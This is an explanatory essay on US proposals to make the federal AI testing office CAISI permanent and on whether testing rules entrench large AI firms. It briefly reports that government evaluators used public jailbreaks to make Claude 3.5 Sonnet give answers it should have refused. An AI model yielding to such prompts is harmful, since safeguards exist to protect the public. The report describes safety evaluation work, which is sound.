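# A permanent federal AI safety institute and pre-deployment testing rules: the arguments and who benefits

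## What safety institutes and testing rules are, and how they can favour large firms

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone make a biological weapon, and develops methods for that testing. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The executive branch created CAISI without a statute of its own, and developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) let it examine their models voluntarily. Congress may change both arrangements. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's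 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called for compulsory government review of powerful models before release. Critics say such rules protect the largest AI companies from competition, because those companies can pay for lawyers and testers and start-ups often cannot. Supporters think that some models are dangerous enough to need federal oversight and that a well-drafted law can spare small firms.

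House Republicans hope to pass the CAISI bill before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but say it is unclear what form that action will take. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks at frontier developers, but does not predict their scope or timing because the president's party will not control Congress.

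### Three separate questions

Congress can make three decisions separately, though much of the argument treats them as a single proposal called "AI regulation". The first is whether the institute should be permanent, which concerns its budget and staff and whether a later administration can close it. The second is whether testing should be compulsory, which concerns developers' obligations to the government. The third is which firms the rules should cover.

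Congress could make CAISI permanent and leave all testing voluntary, or it could make testing compulsory and give the work to another body. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, takes roughly the second approach. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to open their models to the National Security Agency (NSA), according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Either arrangement could cover five companies or five thousand. The start-up objection applies mainly to compulsory testing and to how many companies are covered, because a permanent institute with no power to compel would impose no compliance costs on start-ups.

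An institute that only measures runs tests, publishes its methods and tells the developer what it found, but the developer still decides whether to release, even if the results are bad. A regulator with power over entry can keep a firm out of the market altogether. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. He also wrote that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had cut entry into commercial banking by 60 percent through its power to decide which new banks to insure.

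CAISI has no such power, but a test designed only to measure can become a requirement. Once an agency has published a test, a government purchaser or an insurer can insist on a pass, and a later Congress can write the test into law. So it matters who shapes the test even while it is voluntary.

### The ladder of duties

Duties on developers range from light to heavy. Under voluntary access, developers choose whether to let the government examine their models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 takes this approach. It directs agencies to build a framework in which developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or permits for new models.

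Under safety-test reporting, a developer must send its test results to the government but needs no permission to release the model. A 2023 federal order set this rule for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In an audit, an outsider also checks whether the developer's tests and precautions are good enough. The auditor can be a public agency or a private firm, and it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor.

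The strictest rule is preclearance, under which a developer may not release a model until the government has reviewed or approved it. The American AI Security Act comes close to this. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would examine a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, looking for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed the deadline. This exception matters because without it an understaffed agency could block a model by doing nothing.

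The kind of burden changes as the rules get stricter. Reporting takes staff time, audits add fees, and preclearance also delays release by weeks. These burdens affect small firms differently, so a critic who shows that one is heavy has not shown that the others are.

### Fixed costs

Some compliance costs do not rise in proportion to a firm's size. A company needs someone who understands the law, a documented testing procedure and perhaps an outside auditor whether it has ten thousand customers or a hundred million. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the conclusion but sets out the usual claim that compliance takes money away from innovation, and that this loss can put a start-up dependent on venture capital out of business.

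Suppose a testing rule costs every AI developer $2 million a year, whatever its size, and Congress then considers exempting firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | nothing |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the small firm's cost as a share of revenue is a thousand times the large firm's. The exemption cuts the small firm's cost to zero, while a firm just over the $500 million threshold pays 0.4% of its revenue. That is still twenty times the large firm's share, but probably too little to decide whether a company of that size survives. Crossing the threshold does leave a firm slightly worse off at first, because growing from $499 million to $500 million in revenue brings in $1 million and adds a $2 million cost. At a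 profit margin of 10%, the firm needs another $20 million of revenue, or growth of about 4%, to earn that cost back.

The result depends heavily on the assumed compliance cost of $2 million. If the rule cost $50 million a year, a firm at the exemption threshold would pay 10% of its revenue, and the exemption would have moved the problem from tiny firms to medium-sized ones, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders. Revenue is also an awkward measure for this industry, because a company can have almost no sales and a great deal of investors' money. A threshold based on training computation could cover such a company, but a firm that trains at frontier scale has already spent tens of millions of dollars on computing, so $2 million would add relatively little.

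Exemptions can also reduce safety. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers firms that modify models built by others. High compliance costs might drive such firms out of the market or stop them from entering, but limiting the duties to a subset of firms would make it very hard to catch every risk. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study the same choice. In its game, one player builds a base model and another adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets minimum safety investments badly, overall safety can fall, because the builder relies on the adapter's legal duty and does less itself. An earlier version (2025) adds that placing every requirement on specialist adapters might burden the "little guy". The result comes from a simplified game rather than real-world measurement, but it suggests that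 rules can serve both safety and small firms if the duties fall on the large companies upstream.

To confirm the fixed-cost argument, one would want data on compliance spending by firm size, and evidence that entry fell or exits rose among covered firms but not among similar uncovered ones. The economist Sam Peltzman, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), holds that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour large firms. His examples are drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, after which many small banks closed. But the number of American banks had been falling for decades before 2010, so the closures alone cannot show how much the law contributed. If small AI firms spent little on complying with a rule and kept entering at the old rate, the argument would fail for that rule.

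### Delay

A rule that is cheap to obey can still cause delays. Stigler counted delay among the ordinary costs of regulation. He cited Robert Gerwig's finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative cost of federal review, including delays.

Waiting for a review could hurt either small or large AI developers more. A start-up with one product earns nothing from it during the review but still has to pay for salaries and computers, while a large company has other products to sell. But frontier models go out of date within months, so a wait would cost the leading company much of the period when a new model sells best. A review limited to frontier models would also leave most start-ups free to launch when they liked. Data on waiting times by firm size, and on how often the agency uses its extension, would help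 a lot to settle the question. The critics' claim that review favours large firms would be stronger if first-time applicants waited a long time and familiar companies didn't, and weaker if waits were short and equal.

### Influence over standards

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or its largest firms, steers a regulator or a rule to serve itself. The idea goes back to George Stigler, who argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

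A voter who loses a few dollars to a bad rule has little reason to study it, while an industry that stands to gain billions will pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. Parties need votes and money, so they respond to the industry. Stigler used oil import quotas to explain why industries so often want rules instead of cash. The quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well, but existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new one. He therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

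Stigler's most relevant example is a technical standard. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect roads, and railways had begun to lose freight to trucking. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations, where they competed with trains, and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Across 48 states, Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer and so less exposed to competition, and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation. Road quality stands for the public's interest in undamaged highways, so even in Stigler's data the rules look like a compromise between private interests and a public purpose.

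Other parts of the article are weaker. Stigler tried to predict when states would license occupations from barbers to veterinarians, but more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant. An admiring anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses, starting with Stigler's overclaiming. Stigler also did not think that capture always helps the biggest firms. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. He thought this was typical of industries with many firms. Frontier AI has few firms, but start-ups and their investors have shown that they can lobby too.

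In AI policy, companies are most likely to gain such influence when standards are written. A bill that Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced in October 2026 would have NIST set up a roundtable, with seats for AI companies, to write voluntary standards for defensive uses of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Including the companies makes sense because they know things about their models that officials do not. But they may describe their own methods as best practice, and a smaller rival with a cheaper and equally safe method could then fail to meet the standard.

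There is plenty of evidence of industry influence on AI rules, but little evidence of its effects. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the final EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and counted 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. That count reflects how much pressure reporters noticed, but it cannot show that any resulting rule hurt small firms. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mostly that industry influence would leave regulation weak or absent, rather than produce burdensome rules that shut out rivals. Both fears can be reasonable, but they call for different remedies. A better way to test whether a standard entrenches large companies would be to compare its drafts with its final text and with what those companies had asked for, and then check whether small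 firms could meet it by other means. The claim of entrenchment would be hard to sustain if the final text went against the large companies' requests or left firms free to choose their method.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm might support a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this is profitable. They compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain without first taking such losses, because the rivals cut output and it can immediately raise its price or take market share. It gains even if no rival leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

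Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors that take that price as given. The dominant firm sells whatever buyers want beyond the fringe's supply. When a new rule raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), the fringe supplies less and the price goes up. The dominant firm profits if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, the condition is:

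ΔMC_F / ΔAC_D > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) ε_s]

Here ΔMC_F is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost and ΔAC_D is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. ε is the price sensitivity of buyers, ε_s is that of the fringe's supply, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If both sensitivities equal 1 and the dominant firm has half the market, the right-hand side is 3, so the dominant firm gains from the rule only if it raises the fringe's marginal cost by more than three times as much as the dominant firm's average cost. This threshold rises as buyers become more sensitive to price.

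The theory fits AI testing imperfectly. Its formula concerns marginal cost, but testing is mostly a cost per model and barely changes what a company spends to answer one more customer's query, so a pure testing cost would hardly change the formula's left-hand side. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak note that the traditional theory dealt mainly with variable costs, and they extend it to fixed ones. Salop and Scheffman also recognise that higher average costs can push some small firms out and keep others from entering, which is the more relevant effect for AI rules. The strategy fails unless the rule also covers the challengers just behind the leaders, because a rule that applies to the leaders alone raises no rival's costs.

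Salop and Scheffman say an antitrust case would have to show that the dominant firm profits, its competitors suffer and consumers end up worse off. Consumers can benefit despite a higher price if the rule makes the product more attractive to them, and testing might do that for customers who now hesitate to trust AI systems. Coate and Kleit, writing for the Federal Trade Commission, accepted the theory as valid but found its practical uses "extremely limited"; in the two well-known cases they examined, the facts did not meet its requirements. Lobbying alone proves little, because a firm that wants to hurt its rivals and a firm that sincerely fears its own technology will both ask for regulation. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted in 2023 that even challengers were asking for it. The critics' case would be stronger if, after a rule took effect, the leaders' prices or market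 shares rose while their smaller rivals' costs rose faster than their own.

### Two recent versions of the argument, and their remedies

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf 2025, in *AI & Society*) applies the idea of capture to AI safety at length. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, so influence alone does not qualify. He thinks AI safety is especially vulnerable because the subject is technically difficult, the stakes are high and a few firms hold most of the power. He expects captured rules to entrench incumbents and harm both smaller developers and the public. Metcalf does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. He notes broad public support for safety rules and considers the design of the rule-making process at least as important as its goals. He also reviews several proposals for limiting capture and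 finds them insufficient or undeveloped.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after the illegal liquor sellers and the churchgoers who both favoured laws against Sunday drinking, for different reasons. In R Street's account, the Baptists are safety advocates, many of whom it grants are sincere, and the bootleggers are large AI developers motivated by competitive pressure. The lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. Firms under that much pressure may seek protection from the state, and officials who depend on them for technical knowledge are badly placed to refuse.

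This explains well why a large developer might want a restrictive rule, but it does not identify a rule that has favoured large developers. The competition it describes also works against such a rule, because five or six companies fighting for the lead will often want different rules, and a coalition among them may not hold.

R Street proposes private ordering, in which competing private bodies set and enforce the rules. A body that vouched for unsafe models would lose credibility, and developers would move to a more trustworthy one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses the same distrust of a central regulator. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is even warier of new rules and would have courts apply existing contract, fraud and injury law to AI as cases arise.

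Competition among overseers is an attractive idea, but private overseers can depend on the firms they judge at least as much as public ones do, as R Street's own examples show. It cites credit-rating agencies as a model, but before the 2008 financial crisis the issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that gave those securities top grades. It also cites the Partnership on AI, which several of the largest technology companies founded. If the main problem is that officials must ask the companies how the models work, there is a case for giving the government its own testers, with funding that does not come from the industry. A permanent CAISI could employ them, but it would also give lobbyists a permanent agency to target, and the large developers would be best placed to lobby it.

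## The federal AI Safety Institute and the bills to make it permanent

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and had NIST run it. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the institute's job was to do research, write guidance and evaluate advanced models for safety risks. In February 2024 the department added a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups to help.

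Congress had voted no money for the institute. Paul Winfree, who directed budget policy in the first Trump White House, complained in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* that the institute took $10 million from a federal fund for upgrading government technology. He also criticized its staff, singling out Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent. He objected that the institute had also attracted cultural anthropologists and other academics with limited experience of technology.

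### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their major new models before and after public release. It published its first evaluation that November, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers compared the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development with those of the older Sonnet and two OpenAI models. They found improvement in every area. They also attacked the model's safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions, and got answers the model should have refused to give.

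The institute's second evaluation covered OpenAI's o1, which did better than the comparison models in some areas and worse in others. The institute tested the model before deployment, but customers could not read the results at release. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institute published its findings 13 days later. The delay limits how much the public gains from the testing, though it matters less if the main purpose is to warn the developer and the security agencies.

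The institute also drafted guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In autumn 2025, by then renamed CAISI, it published a report on the national security implications of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Jay Obernolte, the institute's main champion in Congress, called the report "strong" in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*. CAISI could study DeepSeek's models without the company's agreement because anyone can download them. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their best models on their own computers, so CAISI can test an unreleased one only if they agree.

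On his third day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI and told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The institute survived, and the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, celebrated the change before a House committee in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Kratsios wanted the office to concentrate on writing standards, which he thinks NIST does well, Hansen reported for MeriTalk. Most of the office's supporters in Congress want it to have a broader role.

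### The October 2024 letter and the reply

In October 2024, leading AI companies wrote to Congress asking it to establish the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, in law. Winfree's article replied to their letter. He argued that Congress had neither created nor funded the institute, and that the largest companies were now trying to choose their own regulator. He called this "classic regulatory capture" and expected the companies to use the institute to stifle competition.

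Winfree's complaint about authorization was fair when he made it, but it is much weaker now that Congress has appropriated, according to Roll Call, up to $10 million for the office for fiscal 2026. A statute would fix what remains of the problem, so the lack of authorization is an odd reason to oppose one. Winfree also wrote that, besides the $10 million, $337 million from a rural broadband program appeared to be going to the institute. That is hard to reconcile with the office's operating budget, which is $15 million according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to grow.

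Winfree's capture argument is more interesting, but he describes the letter's signatories only as titans of the industry and tech giants, without naming or counting them or saying whether any small firms had joined. A long list of start-ups would weaken his argument but not refute it, since a start-up that rents its models or computing from a large company may have its own reasons to sign what that company signs.

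But a voluntary testing office does not raise a rival's costs, so the argument would have a gap even if every signatory had been a very large company. The companies could have had other selfish motives. They may have hoped that a government evaluation would reassure their customers, and they may have preferred a tester without powers to a regulator with them. If they mainly wanted to avoid a regulator, the danger was the weak regulation that the experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues feared, which would hurt the public more than start-ups.

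Winfree also wrote as if the institute were about to become a regulator. The bills to make it permanent would not give it that role, though a broader draft from one of their sponsors partly supports his view.

### Three bills

In February 2026, Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, brought back an earlier proposal as the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act* (2026). Two months later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which combines more than 20 earlier proposals and deals with CAISI in only one part. The House Science Committee chose a third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a short text by Obernolte that deals only with CAISI.

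| | Future of AI Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | S. 3952 | H.R. 8516 | H.R. 9363 |
| New power to enforce | None | None | None |
| Budget | No sum in the section that creates the center | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Hiring | Wider authority to hire technical experts | Two more years for NIST's existing authority | Up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules |
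| End date | None in the section that creates the center | Six years after enactment | Five years after enactment |
| Duties of companies toward the center | None | None | None |
| Last step | Reintroduced 26 February 2026 | Introduced 27 April 2026 | Passed by committee 25 June 2026 |

None of the three bills would require companies to do anything for CAISI. Lieu's bill expressly rules out forcing private firms to share data. Obernolte's bill has the director arrange voluntary agreements for testing, including classified testing, and denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. So none of the bills would add to a start-up's compliance costs.

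The bills differ more in what they offer small firms. Obernolte's bill would offer voluntary agreements to organizations with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate a "covered frontier system", a term the director would have 180 days to define. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would probably not qualify. The director could choose to evaluate other systems, but the start-up would have no regular way to get an evaluation. The Senate bill would open its testing facilities to "companies of all sizes" and, where practicable, have the government design tests that need little computing power. If buyers start to look for a government evaluation, this difference could matter more to a small firm than anything in the bills about enforcement.

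The bills also differ over who gets to influence the standards. Obernolte's bill has the director consult AI developers before publishing any standard, guideline or best practice, but does not require that small developers be among them. The Senate bill sets up a consortium that includes academics, civil society and companies of various sizes, and the director must consult it at least every quarter. Lieu's bill also has a consortium but does not mention company size. A seat in a consortium is easy to provide but perhaps not a strong protection against capture, because a company with a large policy staff will get more out of quarterly meetings than a company with none. Still, the committee chose Obernolte's bill, which has the least protection of this kind.

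Both House bills forbid any government body from regulating a company using what that company gives the center. Obernolte's also keeps such information secret unless the company agrees to its release, but lets the director publish evaluations. It is unclear how these two provisions fit together, though one sentence in the bill could settle it. If a test result counts as information the company provided, the company could block the release of a bad result. Otherwise, the director could publish it, much as the institute did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

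One of the two House bills would end after five years and the other after six, unless Congress renewed them, so what they propose is not quite permanent.

### Where the bills stand

Obernolte's bill has gone furthest. The House committee approved it unanimously, but that is only an early step. The American Institute of Physics' page on the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after that vote and names five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. Lieu's bill had not had a committee markup by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put the Senate text's CAISI provisions into a much larger discussion draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

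Any of these bills that is not law by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again under different political conditions. Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, and he is writing a new bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the successor to the June draft, known as the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte. According to Crowell & Moring, Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed that NIST lead a process to test and verify AI models. A CAISI statute in 2027 therefore seems at least as likely as one this winter, but it would more probably come with duties for developers, so anyone who wants the testing office without those duties has a reason to hurry.

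### The $100 million figure

Reports on CAISI often mention $100 million a year, a figure with several sources that are easy to confuse. Obernolte said in January 2026 that the office likely needed close to that amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). At the June committee meeting, he called the $20 million in his own bill insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported an increase but wanted to settle the amount later, so the bill passed the committee with $20 million.

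The larger June draft contains the $100 million a year. Vedomosti gives the same annual amount, for 2027 to 2029, for the bill that Obernolte hopes to pass before January. It doesn't name the bill, but the amount matches the June draft better than the bill the committee approved. Three years at $100 million come to $300 million, while the committee's bill would authorize $120 million over six years.

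Even these amounts are only upper limits. An authorization allows Congress to spend up to a given sum, but a separate appropriations law must provide the money each year. Congress could authorize $100 million for CAISI and appropriate only $10 million.

The closest thing to an independent estimate against which to judge the $100 million figure comes from IFP, which calculates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan to prepare the country for advanced AI. That work includes writing standards and following developments abroad, so testing alone would cost less, although more capable models and longer tests could raise the cost. As a rough calculation, if half the budget goes on computing and overheads and each technical employee costs $300,000 a year, $20 million pays for about 33 people and $100 million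 for about 167. With roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, the smaller budget would provide six or seven people per laboratory and the larger one more than thirty, and these people would also have the office's other work to do.

Taxpayers would bear this cost. One argument for a large budget is that small firms would benefit, since they could use tests that a public office develops and gives away instead of paying to develop their own.

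### What a statute would protect

Supporters of a statute hope it would help CAISI keep good staff, build expertise and outlast changes of president. Brookings wanted Congress to fund "well-compensated, nonpartisan technical experts". Pay is an obstacle, because people who can test a frontier model can also work for the company that built it. Obernolte's bill would let the Commerce Department pay its special hires up to the Vice President's salary, which is generous for the civil service but modest by the AI industry's standards. The bill would also limit these hires to 15. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove that limit but also withdrew it. Job security may help with recruitment, but an office that must close in five years offers only limited security, and nobody has shown how many people CAISI has lost for lack of a statute.

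The expertise argument is stronger. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that AI may pose serious national security problems within ten years and possibly within two. He argues that only the federal government could handle these problems, and that it should start building expertise before it knows what rules it will need, because it can't do so in days or months. He points to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model from public use. The government, apparently caught by surprise, improvised with legal powers that Congress had designed for other purposes. An office that already knew the model well might have advised a milder measure, or confirmed that a severe one was necessary. Even opponents of AI regulation have reason to accept this argument, because a government without expertise may still intervene, and do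 it crudely.

It is less clear how much a statute would protect the institute from a hostile president. The institute has already survived one change of president without a law, even though the new president revoked the previous administration's AI order. It did lose its name and some of its emphasis. A law passed this winter with a five-year limit would cover the inauguration of January 2029 and expire before the one in 2033. It would keep an administration from simply closing the office, but a small appropriation or an uninterested director could leave it with little to do. The wording matters somewhat, since under Obernolte's bill the director "shall carry out" a list of duties, while Lieu's lists activities that the center's work "may include". Bullock himself notes that the present Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety.

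NIST's facial recognition testing might be a model for a durable AI testing program. Since 2017, NIST has tested software that developers submit voluntarily and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different ages, races and sexes. Brookings would like CAISI to do something similar for general AI models. This seems a helpful precedent for small firms, because a little-known developer can use a public ranking to prove that its product is accurate. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody should publish the full results of a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

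### Mission growth, access and duplication

Critics fear that a permanent office will keep finding new things to do, and the bills give them some grounds. The Senate text lists 17 functions for CAISI, including examining the supply of computer chips, studying how agencies might use AI against fraud, and listing occupations that deserve priority in job training. With $20 million, the office would probably do several of the 17 badly.

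A change in its legal powers would matter more. The June discussion draft would take CAISI out of NIST, keep it in the Commerce Department and put it in charge of licensing private auditors for AI developers. Bullock calls the role "quasi-regulatory", and the office could write binding rules. Obernolte co-wrote this draft in the same month that his committee bill denied the office any such authority. Winfree's expectation that a testing institute would turn into a regulator was therefore plausible, but only a new act of Congress could make that change. The narrow bill gives little cause for fear to anyone who trusts Congress to reject such a change, though others may reasonably see it as a first step toward regulation.

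CAISI's dependence on the companies is harder to fix. If testers know that they may lose access to the next model after a harsh report, they may soften it without being asked. The 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts a little against this fear, because the institute published an embarrassing finding about one of the only two companies with which it had an agreement, but a single evaluation from its first months is weak evidence. A statute might reduce the dependence if it brought a steady budget and staff who didn't expect to work for the companies next, but without compulsory access the testers would still need the companies' consent. This is awkward for critics who worry about regulatory capture, because the obvious way to end that dependence is to give the institute the power to compel access.

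Other organizations also test AI models, which raises the question of why the government should fund CAISI. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Sen. Budd's office describes a healthy ecosystem of researchers and benchmarking groups that already work with leading laboratories, and says findings should remain open to these researchers and groups. Under the executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency has a large part in assessing frontier models, and its director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

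Private groups can't easily replace CAISI for classified work. Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would assign the reviews to the NSA, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The overlap with the NSA is harder to justify. A civilian office can publish methods and work openly with universities and small companies, which an intelligence agency does reluctantly. If CAISI stopped doing that and tested only in secret for other agencies, it would largely duplicate the NSA's work.

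### An independent agency

Some advocates think a testing office inside the Commerce Department is far too little. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that bipartisan commissioners with staggered terms lead the agency, much as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, so that no president could easily replace them all at once. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for the agency.

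The agency would issue three kinds of license. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 federal reporting rule. A data center above a certain computing speed would need another. The third would apply to anyone who wanted to build an application on a licensed model. The start-up objection is a serious one here, because thousands of small companies build such applications. Each would have to declare the purpose and sector of its product and wait for an answer. ControlAI's proposal would automatically approve applications that closely resemble ones already licensed, but the unusual products that start-ups often offer would not qualify. The proposal would be much easier to defend on competition grounds if it dropped the third license and kept the first.

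The fees would protect the agency from a Congress that wanted to cut its funding, but they would also tie its income to the number and financial health of the companies it licenses. ControlAI acknowledges that moving the office out of Commerce has many advantages and disadvantages, and accepts that Congress might keep it there or put it in another department such as Energy. It advises against putting the office in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because the legal rules on how those bodies deal with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

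Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, go further in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has built on the bill with a framework that includes an independent safety agency. Waiting for an agency would hurt every developer that such a pause covered. The effect on competition would depend on which models Congress included. If the pause covered only the leaders' next models, smaller rivals could use the time to catch up. If it also stopped the rivals, the leaders would go on selling the best models available, and no one could overtake them.

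### Keeping testers apart from regulators

There is a case for leaving CAISI without powers even if Congress creates a regulator. Companies will probably show more to an office that can't punish them, and scientists may measure more honestly when no penalty depends on the result. The ban in both House bills on using shared information for regulation rests on this idea. But the ban has a serious drawback. If CAISI found that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, and the developer released the model anyway, the regulator would have to discover the same fact some other way before it could use it against the company.

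CAISI is usually compared with Britain's UK AISI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the British government founded UK AISI in 2023 to monitor the risks of advanced AI and held back from regulating the development of frontier models. Neither institute can compel companies, but UK AISI seems to have done better. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published document on its GPT-5.6 model, and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models, credit UK AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is an imperfect measure, because companies decide whom to credit and CAISI may have found flaws in classified work that nobody can mention. The difference is still awkward for CAISI, since it is an American office that mainly deals with American companies.

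Transformer attributes much of the British institute's influence to its place in government. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, its interim director came from the communications intelligence agency GCHQ, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Congress could copy some of this through Obernolte's bill, which would include CAISI's director in White House discussions of AI policy and let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. That access may give the office more influence than its modest budget suggests.

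Britain had a tester but no regulator, so its experience can't show Congress how well the two work side by side. Ritchie and colleagues note that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier development but had not yet done so, and they propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced systems. Their proposal suggests that even an admired testing institute does not remove the need for someone with authority to act on its findings. Congress could keep the two jobs separate but connected, for instance by letting CAISI tell a regulator that a model deserves a closer look without handing over the developer's files. The regulator would then investigate using its own powers, and a start-up that asked CAISI for help with a test would not be giving evidence to its regulator.

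## The 2023 order to report safety tests

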